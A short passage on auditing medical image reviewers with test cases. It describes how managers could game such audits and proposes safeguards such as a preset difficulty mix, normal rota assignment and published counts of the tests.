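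Managers have more ways to cheat than reviewers do. They could choose easy images, send test cases to their best reviewers or exclude embarrassing results by calling them invalid. To prevent this, the outside body should set the mix of difficulty in advance, assign cases by the unit's normal rota and publish how many tests were submitted, completed, recognised as tests and excluded.
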